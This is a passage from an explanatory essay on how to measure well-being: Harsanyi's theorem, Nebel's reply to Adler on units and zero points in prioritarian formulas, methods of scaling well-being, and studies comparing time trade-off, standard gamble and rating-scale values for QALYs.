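Anyone else whose overall ranking meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's well-being. The weights may be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view.

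The mathematics is sound, but on the bad-risk reading the assumption about gambles is false. A classical utilitarian would then say that 20 years each for Ann and Bob is as good as 40 for one and death for the other, while Harsanyi's premises imply that the equal outcome is better. The utilitarian therefore can't extend her ranking to gambles without giving up one of the premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could hardly deny utilitarians the conditions he imposes on everyone. This is a fair point on Harsanyi's behalf, but a prioritarian can take the clash as a reason to reject classical utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they aim to answer Sen's criticism, not to establish utilitarianism. Greaves objects instead that if "true well-being" was indeterminate before, a symbol for it is indeterminate too.

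### Units and zeros

Prioritarians who take up Broome's challenge need more than a measure of differences, because many of their formulas also depend on where the zero point is. Nebel (2021) gives an example in *Utils and Shmutils*. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either raise both by 1 unit or raise Bob alone by 3. Suppose we choose the option with the larger sum of the square roots of their levels. If their present level is 0, we should help both (2 versus about 1.73). If it is 100, we should help Bob alone (about 20.15 versus 20.10).

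Even with a fixed zero, the lack of a natural unit of well-being might seem to be a problem for prioritarians. Matthew Adler, whose book Nebel is reviewing, infers from this lack that multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number should never change which distribution is better. Otherwise, he thinks, the ranking would depend on whether we measure well-being in "utils" or in some smaller unit. Only one family of prioritarian formulas, which includes adding square roots, meets this requirement, and it doesn't work if anyone's well-being is below zero.

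Nebel answers that Adler has run together two different operations. Converting kilograms to grams multiplies the number by 1,000 and leaves the object as it was. Making the object 1,000 times heavier is a real change. Water boils at 100°C, so doubling its temperature can matter a great deal, but that doesn't make the degree Celsius a privileged unit. Similarly, a prioritarian can hold that doubling everyone's well-being changes which distribution is better, provided that the formula treats well-being as a quantity with a unit. One such formula adds up

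−e^(−λw),

where w is a person's well-being and λ is a constant measured "per util". It gives priority to the worse off at every level, above or below zero, and doesn't require a fixed zero. If we switch to a smaller unit, w becomes a larger number, λ becomes a smaller one and their product stays the same. The cost is that prioritarians have to believe in a constant that nobody has measured, though Nebel points out that physicists accept a gravitational constant because their best theory needs one.

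This removes an obstacle to prioritarianism, but it doesn't help us choose between the two readings of the woman's answers. Changing from utils to a smaller unit would keep the ratio at 7 to 3. Replacing 7 with 5 requires a different view about how much good her years contain.

### Other ways to build the scale

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk and Greaves discuss several scales that don't start from gambles. Each scale bases its numbers on a different comparison, and most require an assumption about how goods add up.

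| Method | How it assigns numbers | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard gamble | Finds the chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that is as good as the outcome in question | Risk to well-being is neutral |
| Time trade-off | Finds how long in a good state is as good as a longer time in a worse one | The good of a life is the sum of the good at each time |
| Person trade-off | Finds how many people in one state are worth one person in another | Overall good is the sum of people's well-being |
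| Just-noticeable differences | Counts the smallest steps in pleasure that a person can detect | Well-being is pleasure, and every step is equal |
| Ranking of changes | Compares one change with another directly | People can judge which change is better without weighing risks, times or people |

The time trade-off assumes an answer to our question by counting every year in full health the same. It therefore makes 20 such years worth half as much as 40, whatever the woman says about gambles. Given Harsanyi's premises and equal weights, the person trade-off gives the same 0.7 as the gamble, because 20 years for ten people are as good as 40 years for seven (10 × 0.7 = 7 × 1). But a prioritarian will say that the method measures how urgent the benefits are as well as how large.

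Counting just-noticeable differences avoids both gambles and trade-offs, but equally noticeable steps may not be equally large, which was also the problem with Edgeworth's unit. Counting also fails if pleasure varies continuously, because there would then be infinitely many states between any two.

Ranking changes directly looks the most promising, because it puts the fewest restrictions on what well-being is. The mathematician Franz Alt worked out the idea in 1936. If going from death to some length of life is exactly as good a change as going from that length to 40 years, that length is halfway up the scale. But it is hard to say what makes such a comparison true. The woman can't choose between having her first 20 years and having her next 20, because she can't live the later ones without the earlier. We could ask which change she would rather have an even chance of, but then we are using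 gambles again. We could ask whether an official should give one person the first change or another person the second, but then we are using trade-offs between people again. If we avoid both, we have to rely on the sort of introspection that Sen described.

Those who trust such judgements can use them to test Harsanyi's theorem. The economist Charles Harvey proved a similar theorem for utilities built from rankings of changes. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that where both theorems apply, the two kinds of utility coincide. This could support Harsanyi, because two very different methods would give the same amounts. But if we have reason to think the amounts differ, as on the bad-risk reading, the result implies that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is too strong.

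### What happens when people answer

Health economists have to choose a scale, and they often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. To calculate these, they multiply the time a patient spends in each state of health by a number for that state, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Manski and Mullahy quote the usual requirement that a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 must be as valuable as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8, so the numbers must measure amounts of benefit. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses these numbers when deciding which treatments the health service should fund.

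In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks people to imagine living for 10 years in some state of health and then dying, and varies the length of a shorter life in full health until they are indifferent between the two. Indifference at 7 years gives the state a value of 0.7. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used this method to value life with a disease that makes the skin blister. A standard gamble is the method behind the woman's 0.7, with full health as the prize. On a rating scale, people mark a position on a line. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles published between 1966 and 1999 and found all three in wide use, with shares of 40% for time trade-off, 31% for rating scales and 29% for standard gambles.

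*The time horizon matters* compares two of these methods on the same three health states. Between 26 and 35 people valued each state in the first phase, and 101 did in the second. The average values with a 10-year horizon were as follows.

| Health state | Time trade-off, first phase | Standard gamble, first phase | Time trade-off, second phase | Standard gamble, second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
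| Mild | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Moderate | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The standard gamble gave the higher average every time, by 0.04 to 0.10 in the first phase and by 0.02 to 0.05 in the second. We should expect this if people dislike risking death, because they will then demand better odds before they give up a certain life in poor health. The higher numbers are right on the unequal-years reading of such answers, but on the bad-risk reading they wrongly include people's dislike of the gamble in the value of the health state.

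The gaps between health states matter more to an official than the levels. In the second phase, the two methods gave nearly the same gaps. Moving people from the moderate state to the mild one was worth 0.10 by time trade-off and 0.09 by standard gamble. In the smaller first phase, the same improvement was worth 0.09 by one method and 0.04 by the other, so a treatment could look more than twice as valuable depending on the method.

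The values also depended on the length of the horizon. When people in the second phase considered their remaining life expectancy instead of 10 years, the time trade-off value of the moderate state fell from 0.74 to 0.68, and the standard gamble value of the severe state fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance. If the good of a life were the number for each state multiplied by the time spent in it, the horizon shouldn't matter.

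Rating scales seem to differ from gambles more consistently. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, cancer patients valued their own health and seven states that might follow surgery. The rating scale gave a lower average than the standard gamble for all eight. Marking a line involves no sacrifice, so it isn't clear what someone means by putting two states an inch apart. The ends of the line can also vary. *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* describes a version in which young people put the health state they liked best at the top and the one they liked least at the bottom, so a position halfway up that line doesn't mean halfway between death and full health.

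Manski and Mullahy propose that officials avoid the problem by comparing the utility of the median person under each policy, or of the person a tenth of the way up from the bottom, instead of the average utility. This requires only an ordinal scale. Suppose three people would have utilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 under one policy and 0.2, 0.55 and 1 under another. The first policy has the higher average, but if we square all the numbers, as Arrow allowed, the second does. The first policy has the higher median in both cases.

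Manski and Mullahy's proposal still requires comparing people, which they do by treating a given number of years in full health as equally good for everyone. Using the median also means ignoring most of what happens to everyone except the person in the middle. If the worst-off person under the first policy fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the median would stay at 0.6, and an official who looked only at the median would see no loss. She could look at a lower point in the distribution instead, but she would have to decide which one.
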